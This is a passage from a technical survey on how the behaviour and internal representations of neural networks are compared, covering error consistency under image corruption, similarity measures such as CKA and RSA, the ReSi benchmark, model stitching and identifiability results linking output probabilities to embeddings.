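Xu and colleagues avoid the first problem by dividing each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people. They compared 31 models on 14 of the manipulations in model-vs-human, sorted by difficulty for people. The score combined error consistency and misclassification agreement. Under mild distortions, convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did. Under strong distortions, the order reversed, and the error consistency of convolutional networks was close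 to zero for uniform noise and low-pass filtering. Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text, did well in both groups. No model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

A single kappa averaged over all severities would have hidden this reversal, but its cause isn't clear. Convolutional networks may rely on fine texture that strong distortions destroy, as Xu and colleagues suggest, but a network that has lost nearly all its accuracy will have a kappa near zero whatever caused the loss. The families also differ in both training data and architecture. And all 31 models were tested on the same images and compared with the same few people, so the statistical tests, which compare the models' ranks, don't account for the uncertainty that Klein and colleagues found in these data.

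Xu and colleagues suggest that when a mildly distorted image keeps some of its shape and some of its texture, a system that uses shape and one that uses texture can reach the same answer, because the two cues usually go together. A strong distortion that removes one of the cues would then lead the two systems to different answers. If so, high agreement under mild corruption is poor evidence that two systems rely on the same features.

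### What high and low values support

A high kappa between two networks shows that the same images are hard for both. It supports a more specific conclusion only if it is higher than image difficulty alone would produce. One way to check this is to estimate each image's difficulty $d_i$ from a pool of other networks of similar accuracy and replace the usual chance level with the average of $d_i^2 + (1-d_i)^2$. In the pooled fog example, this raises the expected agreement from 0.52 to 0.70, so two networks that agreed on 76% of the images would have a kappa of 0.20 instead of 0.50. This correction works like the adjustment of corruption profiles and has the same weakness. If every network in the pool shares some computation, the correction removes the effects of that computation along with those of difficulty, leaving only what is specific to the two networks.

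As with profiles, the baseline is how closely separate training runs of one architecture agree. In Meding and colleagues' experiments, kappa between a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 was about as high as kappa between two ResNet-18s.

A low kappa supports a firmer but narrow conclusion, that the two networks compute different functions. Networks with the same input-output function are right and wrong on exactly the same images, so any kappa reliably below 1 proves that their functions differ. By itself, it is only weak evidence of how much their internal steps differ. For example, recomputing a ResNet-50's normalisation statistics changes no weights but raises its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. Because of that difference in accuracy, kappa between the two versions cannot exceed 0.77 over the whole benchmark.

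Comparisons between people give reason for similar caution. Ten people identified objects from silhouettes, and the kappas that Athreya and Malladi calculated for pairs of them averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, although these people presumably recognise objects in broadly the same way. Four of the 45 models in the study agreed with the group at least as well as the average pair of people agreed with each other, but Athreya and Malladi warn that such agreement "does not imply human-like internal mechanisms".

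## How similarity inside networks is measured

Counts of right and wrong answers describe only a network's output. To compare earlier stages, researchers show two networks the same images and record each network's activations in a table with one row per image and one column per unit. They then score how similar the two tables are.

The rows of the two tables correspond, but the columns don't, because chance in training determines which unit comes to respond to a feature such as fur. Reordering a layer's units also leaves the network's outputs unchanged, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Unit 17 of one ResNet-18 therefore has no particular relation to unit 17 of another. In convolutional layers, each filter produces an activation for every position in the image, so researchers must also choose between averaging these activations and giving each position its own column.

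### What counts as the same

A similarity measure should at least not depend on the order of the units. A measure is invariant to a change if the change never affects its score. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists six kinds of change to which a measure may be invariant: reordering the units, rotating or reflecting the cloud of points that the images form, multiplying all activations by one positive number, adding a constant to each unit, applying any invertible linear transformation, and applying any affine transformation (a linear one plus constants). A measure cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by a change to which it is invariant, so the choice of measure determines which representations count as the same.

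Researchers disagree about which differences between activations a similarity measure should ignore. According to the survey, Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring every invertible linear transformation, because the next layer could undo it without changing the network's behaviour. Kornblith and colleagues objected that such transformations affect training, and that a measure that ignores them is uninformative when a layer has more units than there are images. If VGG-19's 4,096-unit layer produces linearly independent activation vectors for 1,000 photographs, weighted sums of its units' activations can reproduce any list of 1,000 numbers, one per photograph. These sums could therefore match ResNet-18's activations perfectly, but they could match random noise equally well.

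### Five measures and a test case

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) define and test 24 measures in *ReSi*. The five below cover the main approaches. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of activations for the same $N$ images, with each column's mean subtracted.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids matching units altogether. It takes the distance $d$ between every pair of images within each network and correlates the two lists of distances:

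$$\mathrm{RSA}=\operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(d(X_i,X_j),\;d(Y_i,Y_j)\big).$$

For a thousand photographs, representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses 499,500 distances, one for each pair. If these are ordinary straight-line distances, then rotating a network's activations, reflecting them, adding a constant to them or changing their overall scale does not affect the result. Many studies instead use one minus the correlation between two images' activations as the distance.

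Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores the same changes:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|X^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Up to a constant, the numerator adds the squared covariances between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other. The denominator scales the result so that identical representations score 1. Directions in which activations vary a lot dominate the sum, so CKA can miss a feature that accounts for little variance.

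The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what remains:

$$\min_{Q^{\mathsf T}Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F=\sqrt{\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^{\mathsf T}Y\|_*}\,,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. If both tables are first scaled to a norm of 1, the distance runs from 0 for identical shapes to about 1.41.

Linear regression allows far more freedom. It predicts each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's units and reports the share of variance explained:

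$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_W\|Y-XW\|_F^2}{\|Y\|_F^2}.$$

The result depends on which network is used to predict the other. If $X$ has two units that respond to an edge at orientation $\varphi$ with $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$, and $Y$ has only the first of these, then $X$ predicts $Y$ perfectly but $Y$ explains only half of the variance in $X$. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same score in both directions. It finds the weighted sum of units in each network that gives the highest correlation between the two. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations over all pairs. The score does not change under any invertible linear transformation of either network's responses.

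Nearest-neighbour overlap, or Jaccard similarity, uses only the $k$ images closest to each image. If $\mathcal N_X(i)$ is the set of neighbours of image $i$ in the first network, the score is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{|\mathcal N_X(i)\cap\mathcal N_Y(i)|}{|\mathcal N_X(i)\cup\mathcal N_Y(i)|}.$$

It ignores anything that leaves these sets unchanged, including the distances between images that are far apart.

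The earlier two-unit example shows how much the choice of measure matters. For eight edges at equal steps of $\varphi$, the table compares the original circle of points with its rotated version (both responses shifted by 45 degrees) and its stretched version (second response tripled). It also includes a sixth measure, which pairs the units one to one and averages the correlations within pairs.

| Measure | Closest reading of shared computation | Rotated | Stretched |
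|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (straight-line distance) | Same geometry | 1 | 0.69 |
| Linear CKA | Same geometry | 1 | 0.78 |
| Procrustes distance (0 = identical) | Same geometry | 0 | 0.46 |
| CCA or linear regression | Same information, linearly readable | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour overlap ($k=2$) | Same local geometry | 1 | 0.50 |
| One-to-one unit matching | Corresponding quantities, role untested | 0.71 | 1 |

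All these numbers are correct, but they measure different things, so saying that two networks are "90% similar" is meaningless without specifying the measure.

All six measures compare the networks' activations without intervening on them, so none can show whether a later layer uses what the two networks have in common.

### Matching units across vision models

One-to-one matching looks closest to a search for corresponding steps, because it pairs specific units. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of it to 35 vision models. The models included convolutional networks and transformers, trained with or without labels, but all learned from the same ImageNet photographs.

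The models have different numbers of units, so their units can't all be paired one to one. Soft matching lets each unit split its weight among several units of the other model and finds the split that makes the matched activations as close as possible. The score is the average correlation between each unit in one model and its matched combination of units from the other, measured on images that weren't used for the matching.

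Wu and colleagues then checked how well each measure separates families of models, where the models in a family share an architecture and a training method. They subtracted the average similarity between families from the average similarity within families, then divided the result by the typical spread of the scores. This ratio was 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for CKA and 3.59 for soft matching. Linear regression separated the families less well.

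Clear separation between model families does not prove that a measure captures the right kind of similarity, because a good measure should not separate families that have converged on the same computation. The weaker separation under regression may mean that the families share much of their linearly readable information but arrange it differently.

Soft matching also measures only correlation. Suppose two networks each have a unit that responds to fur. The units would match even if the first network relied on its unit to recognise dogs and the second gave its unit almost no weight. Only interventions on both units could show whether they play the same role.

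### The ReSi benchmark

Representations have no agreed true similarity against which to check a measure. ReSi therefore uses six tests in which there is some independent reason to expect certain pairs to be more alike. It covers 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of the tests compare networks that differ only in their random seed:

- Accuracy difference: pairs with a larger gap in accuracy should have less similar representations.
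- Output difference: pairs that assign more different probabilities to the categories should have less similar representations.

The other four tests rely on how the researchers trained the networks or on the order of the layers:

- Random labels: networks trained on correct labels should differ from networks that memorised partly or wholly random ones.
- Shortcuts: networks should differ according to how reliably an artificial clue gave away the label during training.
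- Augmentation: networks trained with different amounts of image alteration should differ, even on unaltered test images.
- Layer order: neighbouring layers of one network should be more alike than distant ones.

The next table gives the results for ResNet-18 on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. The figures for accuracy, output and layer order are rank correlations. The other three measure how well the scores separate the groups, where 1 means perfect separation.

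| Test | RSA | CKA | Procrustes | Regression | Neighbours | Soft unit matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| Output difference | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Random labels | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Augmentation | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
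| Layer order | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

No measure does best on every test. Soft unit matching tracks differences in output better than the other five but is the worst at detecting augmentation and the order of layers. Rankings also change with the type of data. Across all tests, CKA came first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap was the best overall choice for vision, although few earlier studies had used it.

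The first two rows matter most for inferring representation from behaviour. Among ResNet-18s that differ only by seed, even the best measure in the table correlates at just 0.45 with differences in output. This may be partly because such networks differ so little that noise hides the relationship. Still, these scores predict small behavioural differences poorly, and inferring the scores from those differences presumably works just as poorly.

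The results on shortcuts are more encouraging, since nearly every measure in the table separated networks that had learned to rely on different clues. The test design helped, because the test images had randomly assigned shortcuts, so the shortcut and the real content pointed to different answers. The separation might have been much weaker on images where the two agreed.

ReSi compares only the last hidden layer, except in its test of layer order. The ReSi paper also acknowledges that two networks could behave identically but work differently inside, which would confound tests that group networks by how they were trained.

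### Whether two networks ignore the same changes

The measures so far compare two networks' responses to a fixed set of images. Robustness is largely a matter of ignoring irrelevant changes to an image, and these measures don't show which changes leave each network's representation unaffected. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) introduced Similarity Through Inverted Representations (STIR), which measures how far two networks ignore the same changes.

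One network, $m_1$, serves as the reference. For each image in a set $X$, an optimiser starts from random pixels and adjusts them until $m_1$ has almost the same activations as for the original. The resulting images $X'$ are nearly indistinguishable from $X$ to the reference network, though they may look quite different to a person. The second network, $m_2$, then processes both sets, and CKA compares its two responses:

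$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2\mid m_1)=\frac1k\sum_{X'}\mathrm{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\,m_2(X')\big),$$

averaged over $k$ repetitions. A high score means that $m_2$ also treats the reconstructed images much like the originals. The direction matters here too. A useless network that gives the same output for every image ignores everything that any other network ignores, but the reverse isn't true.

Nanda and colleagues compared pairs of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The last column shows how often both networks gave the same label to the reconstructed images.

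| Pair, and network used as reference | CKA | STIR | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary, first as reference | 0.97 | 0.56 | 35% |
| Both ordinary, second as reference | 0.97 | 0.61 | 52% |
| Both adversarially trained, first as reference | 0.94 | 0.94 | 90% |
| Both adversarially trained, second as reference | 0.94 | 0.93 | 89% |
| One of each, adversarially trained as reference | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56% |
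| One of each, ordinary as reference | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14% |

Two networks trained without adversarial examples were nearly identical by CKA on ordinary images, yet they had rather different invariances. Their early layers shared most invariances and their later layers shared fewer, whereas adversarial training raised the shared invariance of all layers to a similarly high level. ResNets shared more invariances with one another than with VGG networks, but after adversarial training even different architectures scored highly.

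Networks can reach similar robustness with different invariances. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with standard adversarial training and two alternatives, TRADES and MART. All three networks had similar accuracy on clean and adversarially perturbed images, but their STIR scores, which measure shared invariance, were only around 0.5, except between standard adversarial training and TRADES. Two runs of standard adversarial training scored above 0.9, so the seed can't explain the low scores. This result concerns adversarial robustness, measured by a single accuracy figure, not accuracy across different corruptions.

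STIR also has limits. The reconstructed images start from noise, so two networks could treat them differently and still agree on every foggy photograph. The score also depends heavily on the method used to search for these images. When the optimiser searched for images that the reference network could not distinguish from the originals but that changed the second network's activations as much as possible, every pair scored below 0.1, including the two adversarially trained networks. Because STIR relies on CKA, it would also miss a change that shifted all of the second network's activations by the same amount.

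A high similarity score is evidence that two networks keep and discard the same information about an image, but it reveals little about the steps they use to do so.

### Joining one network to another

Model stitching tests whether one network can work with another's representation. The investigator takes the early layers of a sender network $B$ and the later layers of a receiver network $A$, then inserts a small trainable layer $s$ between them. All other weights stay fixed. For convolutional networks, the stitch usually takes weighted sums of the sender's channels at each position in the image. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, score the result by the stitching penalty at layer $\ell$,

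$$\min_s\;\mathcal L\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell}\big)-\mathcal L(A),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the error on the test task. A penalty of 3 points means that replacing the receiver's early layers with the sender's costs 3 points of accuracy.

The early layers of one ResNet could replace those of another that differed only in its initial weights, with a penalty of at most about 3 points. The penalty was at most about 5 points between a network trained with labels and one trained without, although CKA between such networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. When the early layers came from an untrained network, the penalty was high, especially if the networks were joined at a later layer, so the stitch alone could not explain the low penalties between trained networks. Bansal and colleagues took those low penalties as support for the idea that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

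They also argue that stitching can ignore differences that don't affect a layer's useful content. Adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with other networks, even though the useful content is unchanged, but a stitch can give those units no weight. Stitching is also a kind of intervention, because it changes the input to the receiver's later layers and measures the effect on the answers, while some other measures only compare activations.

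Doubts about stitching began when Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a sender network's late layers could feed a receiver network's much earlier ones with high accuracy. This was surprising because late layers have presumably discarded much of the detail that early layers normally pass on. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the stitch produces activations that differ from the receiver's usual ones but happen to give similar results.

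Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, made the problem much clearer with networks designed to use different cues. One was trained to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it had to use shape. Another was trained only to name plain patches of colour. On test images where each digit always had the same background colour, a network combining the colour network's early layers with the digit network's later layers outperformed the digit network alone.

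Some information about shape could have leaked through the colour network, so Smith and colleagues trained and tested a stitch on plain colour patches only, with a receiver that had learned from grey digits. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits. They also replaced the sender with clusters of random numbers, one cluster per category. When they fed these into the later layers of an ImageNet network, accuracy was 96.6% to 100% from the third block onwards, compared with the network's normal 76.1%.

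They favour the explanation that, once a sender has a separate cluster for each category, the stitch only has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired answer. If ten cluster centres are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten targets. In another experiment that fits this explanation, a digit network stitched to itself could learn to call every 0 a 1, every 1 a 2, and so on, especially at later layers, even though its representations of 0 and 1 are not the same.

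Some of these experiments train the stitch on a task the receiver never learned, which is not the usual procedure. The first colour experiment follows the usual procedure, and it is enough to show that a low penalty can't establish that two networks use the same cues. A high penalty is also ambiguous, because training may have failed to find a good stitch.

### Making the stitch respect invariances

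In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) combine stitching with the reconstructed images used in STIR. For each training image, they generate an image $x'$ that the sender represents in almost the same way. They train the stitch on these images to reproduce the complete receiver's outputs for $x'$, and test the stitched network on ordinary images.

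This makes it harder to connect unrelated cues. Suppose the sender recognises cats only by a coloured pixel added to every cat photograph. An image that the sender can't distinguish from such a photograph may not contain a cat, so the receiver, which recognises cats by their appearance, may classify it as something else. A stitch trained on that classification isn't trained to translate "coloured pixel" into "cat".

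The method worked as intended on CIFAR-10. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into the same ResNet-18: the network itself, a copy trained from another seed, a network first trained without labels, and one that had learned to use coloured pixels. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four. With the reconstructed images, agreement fell across the senders in that order, more sharply than with ordinary stitching, and reached chance for the coloured-pixel network.

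Poor image quality is unlikely to be the cause. A stitch trained on the same reconstructed images, but with the original photographs' labels as targets, gave results similar to those of ordinary stitching, so the images still contained the information the sender needed. This control shows that the remedy works only if the receiver's own responses guide the stitch's training.

Researchers had earlier used ordinary stitching to argue that adversarially trained and standard networks are functionally similar. The new method showed differences between the two kinds of network, and agreement was highest for pairs of adversarially trained networks, consistent with the STIR results. Athanasiadis and colleagues found the same pattern in other architectures, including vision transformers.

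They caution that there is no independent standard of functional similarity, so they had to judge stitching by whether its results made sense. Variants of stitching also differ in how much agreement they find and how well they avoid unintended cues. Even a high score doesn't establish that two networks share causal mechanisms, because a stitch replaces a whole layer at once, whereas an interchange intervention swaps only a few chosen units.

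## What behaviour under corruption can mathematically determine about representations

A corruption test changes the images that go into a network and records the labels that come out. Two networks with the same input-output function give the same answer to every corrupted image, so their corruption profiles are identical, however different the networks are inside. Error consistency and misclassification agreement can't detect those internal differences either, because they also use only the networks' answers. Testing more corruptions or photographs doesn't solve this, because even the complete input-output function does not determine what the hidden layers compute.

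A corruption test can prove that two networks have different input-output functions. If their error rates differ on the same image files, they must have classified at least one image differently. But this doesn't tell us where in the networks the difference arises. Suppose a network passes two numbers $(x_1,x_2)$ through two layers without changing them. Doubling the first number in either layer changes the output to $(2x_1,x_2)$, but the hidden layer's values change only if the doubling happens in the first layer.

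Matching profiles therefore do not imply matching representations, because networks with the same profile may compute different functions, and even networks that compute the same function may have different representations. How much those representations can differ is a mathematical question.

### Four networks with one function

Call the unmodified network A. Both of its weight matrices are the identity matrix. Network B multiplies the first number by ten in its first layer and by a tenth in its second:

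$$W_1^B=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2^B=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2^BW_1^B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A and B give the same output for every input, but their hidden layers represent the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) differently. In A, the hidden activations equal the inputs and are fairly similar, with a cosine of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ for the angle between them. In B, the activations are (0, 1) and (10, 1), which are almost at right angles, with a cosine of $1/\sqrt{101}\approx0.10$.

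Corrupting the inputs does not reveal the difference. If a corruption adds 0.2 to the first number, A's hidden activations change by 0.2 and B's by 2, but both outputs change by 0.2. So a corruption test can't measure how strongly a corruption disturbs a hidden layer.

One could object that A and B differ only in their units of measurement. Multiplying the first hidden unit of A by ten gives the hidden layer of B, so a measure that ignores invertible linear transformations, such as canonical correlation analysis, treats the two layers as identical.

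Networks with identical outputs can differ even under such a measure. Suppose the inputs include a third number, $x_3$, that the task does not require, and A discards it in its first layer. Network C computes the same outputs as A but has an extra hidden unit with activation $10x_3$ and an outgoing weight of zero, so the unit never affects the output. No linear transformation can reconstruct this unit from A's hidden layer, which has lost $x_3$. The difference depends on the extra unit containing information that A's hidden layer lacks. If its activation were $x_1+x_2$, a weighted sum of A's units would predict it perfectly.

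Network D fails differently. Its two hidden units hold the sum $x_1+x_2$ and the difference $x_1-x_2$, from which its second layer recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$. The table compares all four networks, assuming the three inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

| Network | Hidden units | Linear CKA with A | Hidden variance that A predicts linearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1,\;x_2$ | 1 | 100% |
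| B | $10x_1,\;x_2$ | 0.71 | 100% |
| C | $x_1,\;x_2,\;10x_3$ | 0.01 | 2% |
| D | $x_1+x_2,\;x_1-x_2$ | 1 | 100% |

C has almost no similarity to A on either measure, yet it produces its output by the same steps. One unit carries $x_1$, another carries $x_2$, and overwriting the third changes nothing. D has exactly A's geometry up to scale, but its units play different roles. If we run each network on (0, 1) and overwrite the first hidden unit with its value for (1, 1), A outputs (1, 1) and D outputs (0.5, 1.5). Intervening on weighted sums of D's units could still reveal $x_1$, so whether D follows different steps depends on how finely one describes them. Even when the input-output function is fixed, neither similar geometry nor corresponding steps guarantees the other.

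### Noise in the images and noise in the weights

These four networks are special cases of a general result. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe every hidden layer that a two-layer linear network can have while it solves a task as well as possible. Such a network computes $\hat y=W_2W_1x$. As long as the hidden layer is not too narrow, the weights minimise the mean squared error exactly when

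$$W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}=\Sigma_{yx},$$

where $\Sigma_{xx}$ describes how the inputs vary together and $\Sigma_{yx}$ how the targets vary with the inputs. The set of all weights that satisfy this equation is the solution manifold. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leads to another point on the manifold, which is how one gets from A to B. There is further freedom in how the hidden layer treats inputs that are irrelevant to the task, as in C, and input directions that never occur in the training data.

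This freedom is so large that the hidden layer can look like almost anything. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had to place sixteen items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories. They chose weights that solved the task perfectly and made the hidden activations form an elephant when drawn as a picture.

Robustness to noisy inputs does little to reduce this freedom. Suppose independent noise $\xi$ with variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs every input. The error on an input then becomes $(W_2W_1x-y)+W_2W_1\xi$. Since the noise averages to zero and is unrelated to the input, the expected loss is

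$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|W_2W_1\|_F^2+\text{constant}.$$

Only the product of the two matrices appears in the formula. A and B have the same product, so the noise harms both equally. The most robust solutions are those whose product has the smallest norm, so they ignore input directions the training data never used. This condition restricts the overall function, but the hidden layer can still take nearly any form. Low error on a second dataset doesn't restrict the hidden layer either. Gaussian noise on an image is input noise of this kind, so in the linear case two networks can both be as robust to it as the task allows and still have very different representations.

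Noise in the weights has a different effect. Noise in $W_2$ does more damage when the hidden activations are large, and noise in $W_1$ does more damage when the weights in $W_2$ are large. With conveniently scaled noise and $P$ training inputs collected in a matrix $X$, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\Big(\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2+\text{constant}\Big).$$

For the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1), the first two terms sum to 3 + 2 = 5 for A and 102 + 1.01 ≈ 103 for B. The lowest sum for any network with the same outputs is about 4.5. Braun and colleagues prove that all networks that reach the minimum have the same hidden geometry and differ only by a rotation or reflection. An extra unit like the one in C increases the sum without helping the task, so the most robust networks do not have one.

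A corruption test changes the images but not the weights, so it can't distinguish networks that respond identically to every image. Damaging the weights, as Wang and Bagci did with language models, could in principle distinguish them.

Braun and colleagues also simulated what happens when researchers compare hidden layers without knowing which kind of solution they have. They let small linear networks drift at random along the solution manifold, then used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. Predictions were slightly better on average when the two networks computed the same function, but accuracy depended more on whether the hidden layers carried inputs that the task doesn't need. Hidden layers that had dropped those inputs were poor predictors of hidden layers that had kept them, even when both networks computed the same function.

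### The same test with nonlinear networks

Nobody has a complete description of the solution manifold for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues ran experiments. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each hidden unit was a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. They then optimised the weights of one trained network until its hidden activations for 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer to any training image.

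This shows that a set of correct answers does little to determine a network's representations. But the optimisation preserved only the labels for the training images, so the network's answers to corrupted digits may well have changed. A second experiment is more relevant because its changes to the networks left the outputs themselves intact. Braun and colleagues applied four of these changes to networks trained from eight different starting points, then added noise to the inputs or the weights.

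| Change to the network | Test error under input noise | Test error under weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Scale a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down | Unchanged | Higher |
| Add units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights | Unchanged | Higher |
| Duplicate units and halve the outgoing weights | Unchanged | Higher, but less so |
| Change first-layer weights for input directions absent from the data | Higher | Unchanged |

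The first three changes preserve the output for every possible image, so input noise did not reveal any of them. The fourth preserves the output only for images like those in the dataset. For example, if a pixel at the edge is black in every image, its weights have no effect until noise changes the pixel's value. Input noise therefore revealed the one change that altered the input-output function, which clean test images had not revealed. Corruption tests detect differences between functions better than clean accuracy does, but they cannot detect internal differences that leave the function unchanged.

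### When the outputs do determine the last hidden layer

A classifier's complete output probabilities contain much more information than its answers. Under some conditions they determine the last hidden layer up to a linear transformation. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, build on this result for models of the form

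$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\big(f(x)^{\mathsf T}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\!\big(f(x)^{\mathsf T}g(y')\big)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, the $M$ activations in the last hidden layer, and $g(y)$ is the list of weights connecting those activations to category $y$. Most image classifiers have this form, apart from a constant added to each category's score.

The proof is short. Suppose a second model, with embedding $f'$ and weights $g'$, assigns the same probabilities to every image. The log-ratio between the probabilities of any category $y$ and a reference category $y_0$ must then be the same in both models:

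$$f(x)^{\mathsf T}\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)=f'(x)^{\mathsf T}\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big).$$

Choose $M$ categories besides the reference and put their difference vectors into the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$. This gives $L^{\mathsf T}f(x)=L'^{\mathsf T}f'(x)$ for every image. If $L$ is invertible, then

$$f(x)=Af'(x),\qquad A=(L^{\mathsf T})^{-1}L'^{\mathsf T},$$

so a single linear transformation turns one model's embeddings into the other's. The transformation is also invertible if the embeddings of the first model span all $M$ dimensions. Together, the two requirements on difference vectors and embeddings are known as the diversity condition.

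*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) points out that, for supervised classifiers, the diversity condition requires at least $M+1$ categories. Language models usually have enough because their vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, but image classifiers often have too few.

| Network | Features in last hidden layer | Categories | Difference vectors | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
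| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 512 | 1,000 | 999 | Yes |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | 999 | No |
| VGG-19 on ImageNet | 4,096 | 1,000 | 999 | No |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | 9 | No |

In ResNet-50, the 999 difference vectors span at most 999 of the 2,048 dimensions. Activations can change along the remaining 1,049 or more without changing any output probability, like the extra unit in C. The theorem could apply to two ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, but not to ResNet-18 and VGG-19, which also have embeddings of different sizes. *All or None* (2024) relaxes both requirements but uses a looser definition of equivalence between models.

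Even for two ResNet-18s, a corruption test cannot establish that the theorem's condition holds, because the theorem requires their probabilities to match for all 1,000 categories on all images. The test records only whether each network's top category was correct on a finite sample.

### When outputs are close but not equal

Separately trained networks practically never have identical output probabilities, so it matters whether nearly equal probabilities imply nearly equivalent embeddings. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

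$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)},$$

averaged over images. It is zero only when the probabilities are identical, and minimising the standard training loss for classifiers amounts to minimising a KL divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings are far from linearly related. Their construction gives each category a weight vector of the same length $\rho$ in a different direction, and places the embeddings of the category's images near that direction. The second model swaps the positions of some categories, moving their images and weight vectors together. Each image stays closest to its own category's vector, but its neighbouring categories may change. As $\rho$ grows with both models' embeddings held fixed, the two models assign nearly all the probability for each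 image to the same category, and the KL divergence approaches zero.

| Length $\rho$ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation between embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The arrangement of the categories mainly affects the probabilities of unlikely labels. If a model gives a picture of a truck a one-in-a-million chance of being a horse rather than a ship, the KL divergence hardly changes and accuracy doesn't change.

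Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, which they limited to two-dimensional embeddings so that the arrangement could be plotted. In one network, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. Two networks can therefore perform about equally well with differently arranged embeddings, at least when two dimensions leave little room for ten categories. This does not directly confirm the theorem, because the KL divergence was about 1.1, which is not small.

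If fog pushed the embedding of a truck into a neighbouring cluster, the first network might classify it as a ship and the second as a horse. Misclassification agreement can detect this difference, but error rates cannot, because they count both answers simply as errors.

### Measures of output that do constrain the embeddings

Other ways of measuring closeness between outputs do guarantee similar embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues propose a distance that compares log-probabilities instead of probabilities, so it takes full account of unlikely labels. If two models are within $\epsilon$ of each other, and some further conditions hold, the dissimilarity of their embeddings is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of embedding dimensions. This dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. That threshold is 0.25 for the two-dimensional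 CIFAR-10 networks, but the measured distance was about 1.55. With 512 dimensions, the threshold would be about 0.001.

A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance. A model's logits $u(x)$ are its category scores before their conversion into probabilities, here shifted to average zero, and the logit distance is the root mean squared difference between two models' logits:

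$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb E_x\,\|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2.$$

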